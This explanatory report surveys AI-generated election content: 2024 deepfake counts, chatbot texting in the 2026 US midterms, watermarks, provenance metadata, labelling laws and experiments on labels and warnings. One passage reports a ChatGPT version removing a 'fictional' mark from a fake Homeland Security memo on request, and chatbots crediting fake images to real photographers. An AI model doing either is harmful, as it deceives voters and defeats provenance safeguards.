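### Counting fakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. Several groups tried to count how much AI-generated content appeared in them and found little, though they counted different things.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined every case in a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan considered what it would have cost to make something equivalent without AI. They concluded that it would usually have been cheap, since an actor, an ordinary editing program or a misleading caption would have been enough. This comparison helps show what AI added. But the database includes only cases that reporters noticed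 and judged worth recording, so the even split may not hold for AI content in general.

In its 2024 series *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases during the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the US presidential election, it reported no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result, but said the data were too limited to rule out an effect. A count of viral cases leaves out content in private messaging groups, which researchers can't see, and fakes good enough that nobody recognised them.

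Meta, which had the broadest view of the three, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Facebook, Instagram and Threads around major elections. This figure covers only posts that fact-checkers examined. It is also a share of items, so it doesn't measure how many people saw them.

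These results make it hard to believe that fakes flooded the 2024 elections, as some commentators had predicted, but they don't measure how many votes AI changed. That number depends on how many voters saw each item, how much more likely it made them to change their vote than whatever they would otherwise have seen, and whether other messages counteracted it. One convincing recording released the night before a close election might decide it, even if a thousand clips that nobody believed had changed no votes. All three counts also cover only fixed content such as images, video and audio, not private conversations with chatbots, where the experiments find the larger effects.

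### Chatbots and AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly. Convos, one of the organisations behind the Wisconsin texts, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had signed up about half that number, according to OPB. Vector Political had by then sent 2.5 million texts and counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

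Some candidates adopted the tools reluctantly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. His campaign used chatbots to text voters, although he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres. Such systems work from material the campaign has approved, can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, but only some are designed to persuade. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which ordinary political texts slightly increased turnout.

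Campaigns also use AI in ways that don't involve voters talking to a chatbot. Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that Republican campaigns have used Aaru, a company that simulates populations of voters with AI agents, to run mock polls and predict how people would respond to an advertisement. If the predictions are good, AI could make a campaign's messages more effective even when those messages are written by people and shown on television, and a count of AI-generated content would miss this effect. AI-made advertisements are more visible, and FiftyPlusOne, a site that covers polling, notes that at least 29 states have passed laws to ban or restrict them.

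Election results alone do not show whether a campaign's use of AI changed votes. Campaigns choose whether to use AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in money, staff or desperation. Parsi was an underdog before he sent any texts, so he could lose even if the chatbot gained him votes. He could also win without its help, because the economy, the candidates and the national mood all move votes by more than a texting campaign plausibly could.

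Polling errors are an even poorer guide to AI's effect. National polls overstated Joe Biden's lead in 2020 by about 4 points, before modern chatbots existed, so an error of that size in 2026 could occur without AI persuasion. Successful persuasion might also produce no error. A voter whom a chatbot persuaded in September would report the new preference to a pollster in October, and the poll would match the result. Persuasion would cause an error only if it came after the last polls or changed who voted.

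## Labels, watermarks and trust in genuine material

Laws and company policies on AI-generated media mostly try to let people know which material is artificial. They rely on four tools that work in different ways:

- Detection software examines finished content for traces that a generator leaves behind, and estimates how likely it is that AI made it.
- A watermark is a signal that the generator places in the content itself. It is usually hidden, such as a pattern in an image's pixels that only software can find.
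- Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that lists the tool that made it and any later edits. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted an industry standard for it called C2PA.
- A label is the notice that a viewer sees, such as "AI-generated". A platform may base it on any of the other three tools or on what the uploader declares.

### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a realistic picture of a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, then posts it on social media. A label can affect a viewer only if the generator marks the image, the mark survives editing and upload, the platform reads the mark and displays a label, and the viewer notices it. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would notice a label on only about a third of such images (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure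 is hypothetical, but real systems have weaknesses at every step.

The first step, adding the mark, depends on whoever controls the generator. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the mark out, and companies change their practices. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools during 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring but had stopped by October. In the first round of tests, one version of ChatGPT would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version then removed the mark on request. OpenAI has since fixed this.

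Metadata is easily lost before it reaches the viewer. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a screenshot removes it. Platforms that don't support the metadata standard may also strip it. A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but a moderately skilled person can usually remove it.

A surviving mark is useful only to software that can read it. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that California's new law does not require companies to make their marks readable by other companies' tools. OpenAI's software may therefore not recognise an image from Gemini. Some companies can't reliably recognise their own output either. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 audit,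 conducted with the digital rights group WITNESS, of 13 companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator.

People may also ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center's researchers generated fake election images, audio and video and asked several chatbots whether the material was real. Most could not identify the fakes, even those they had made themselves. Norden said that some linked fake images to real events or credited them to real photographers. When the researchers repeated the test after California's law took effect in August, only Gemini checked the metadata, and its performance improved. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots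 were still not looking for the required marks.

When Gemini found no metadata, it reported this and advised the user to look for other evidence. This is the right response, because an image without metadata may be genuine or may be an AI image that has lost its metadata.

Platforms decide whether to display a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that most large platforms rely on uploaders to declare realistic synthetic content, and usually apply automatic labels only to content made with the platform's own tools. Someone who wants to deceive has no reason to declare anything. Even when a label appears, viewers may overlook or disbelieve it. In one experiment cited in the 2025 safety report, warnings raised the rate at which participants detected deepfake videos of a public figure from 10.7% to 21.6%, so participants who were warned still missed almost four in five.

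Detection software needs no mark, so it avoids the first two steps. However, it makes mistakes. For example, it tends to classify the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated. If most content were genuine, even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag a lot of it. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of the AI images and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 450 AI images and 475 genuine ones.

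### Labelling duties in force in December 2026

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment set that date, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). The act covers companies whose AI generators are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a detection tool and add provenance disclosures to images, video and audio. The duties do not extend to text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, so articles like those the Iranian group placed under invented bylines would not need a disclosure. Legislators are already considering changes to several requirements. The amendment also created duties for large platforms and makers of recording devices, which take effect later.

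New requirements under the EU's AI Act began to apply on the same day. The Act requires people and organisations that use AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. According to Indicator, every company offering a generator in the EU had until 2 December to make its output detectable in some way, but only the 82 signatories of the relevant part of a code of practice agreed to build a detector.

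China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They apply to content-sharing platforms as well as AI providers, so they also cover the point where viewers see the label.

These laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on public opinion, and early compliance has been poor. According to Indicator, the seven companies without a public detector appeared to be breaching their obligations.

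### Informing people and reducing influence

Policymakers want labels to tell people which content is artificial, and often also to reduce the influence of misleading content. But a label can tell people that content is artificial without reducing its influence.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether AI labels make messages less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The AI label was believed by 94.6% of those who saw it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no detectable difference.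 Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than without one (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might still have weakened the message a little, but probably by less than a fifth.

The experiment was an imperfect test of the labels that platforms use. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI wrote the message. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors, so readers had no falsehoods to guard against. Arguably, a label should not make an accurate argument less persuasive, since the argument's quality does not depend on who wrote it.

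Labels on misleading images reduce belief somewhat. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post.

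Because every image in that study was misleading, any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included true posts as well. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU, combining true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Participants saw no labels, correct labels or labels that were occasionally wrong.

People were slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images when the images were labeled (84.9% correct, compared with 82.1% without labels). But they also became less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

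To measure the overall result, the researchers calculated each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims the person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At those averages, someone who believes half of all false claims would believe 68% of true claims without labels and 66% with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but policymakers want labels to increase d′.

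The same problem arises with text. Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that people doubted headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article. In a probability sample of UK adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that a label made an article seem less accurate, but its other effects were limited.

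A video can influence people even when they have been told that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among people who received no warning and 0.62 among those warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 in a control group, for whom background noise hid the confession. More than a third of the video's influence (0.91 of 2.43 points) therefore remained despite the warning.

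Each group in that experiment had fewer than 50 people, but *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a study of 1,250 people, using a video in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning stayed on screen for at least five seconds before the video, so it probably got more attention than a small label in a feed would. But both studies used invented cases, and participants may have treated the video as a clue to how the story was meant to go. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations of this kind.

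Warning people that an AI could be trying to persuade them may work better than labelling its text as AI-written. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable benefit.

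That percentage may overstate how well the warning works. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning reduced persuasion by 2.1, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 without it. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, but the researchers did not test whether it also makes people resist accurate information. The warning might lose its effect on people who see it every day, and a propagandist who runs a chatbot would not display it voluntarily.

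### General distrust or adaptation

The 2025 safety report left open whether convincing fakes would make people distrust information in general or whether people would adapt by changing how they judge credibility. If, for example, people now believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, general distrust would lower both figures, perhaps to 55% and 25%, while successful adaptation would lower only the figure for false stories.

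In experiments, general warnings about deepfakes have made people trust genuine material less, at least briefly. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a genuine video in which an actor playing the official confessed. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered the average rating of the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. Spearing and colleagues cite other studies in which general warnings reduced trust in all content but did little to help people detect fakes.

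Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and the advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some of these responses played on uncertainty about what is true, while others tried to rally supporters against opponents. Both kinds increased support for the politician, even among people from the opposing party.

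Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes one of the experiments, in which 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician. That share was 32% to 34%, about a quarter lower, among people who also read the false claim. When people saw the scandal on video, the false claims mostly had no effect.

This exception for video may not last. Realistic video has become much easier to generate since the study appeared in February 2024, so it is now more plausible to claim that a genuine recording is fake. Schiff and colleagues also found that the false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. Individual politicians could therefore escape blame without any decline in trust appearing in surveys.

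The best evidence for adaptation comes from a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues showed some readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper's own, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers. Campante and colleagues say this amounts to about a third fewer cancellations, which implies that only about 3% of these readers would otherwise have cancelled.

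The experiment with newspaper readers suggests that a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes become more common, even if readers trust it slightly less. But these readers already had a reputable newspaper to turn to. The experiment does not show what people would do if they distrusted every established outlet, or whether a new publication could earn the same loyalty.

It also shows why worry about fakes is a poor measure of lost trust. Concern rose three times as much as trust fell, and people read more news. Survey respondents who report being worried may fear that other people will be fooled, or may have become better at checking sources. *Echoes of Doubt* also reports that concern about misinformation is relatively high, even though people encounter it less often than is commonly assumed.

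To distinguish distrust from adaptation, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and regularly test which stories they believe from a mixture of true and false ones. Records of what those people read and pay for would show whether their answers matched their behaviour. Trust in news also changes for other reasons, such as political attacks on the press, so the researchers would have to compare people or countries with different exposure to AI-generated material. Researchers who need a baseline from before generators became widely available in 2022 will have to build on surveys that were already running.
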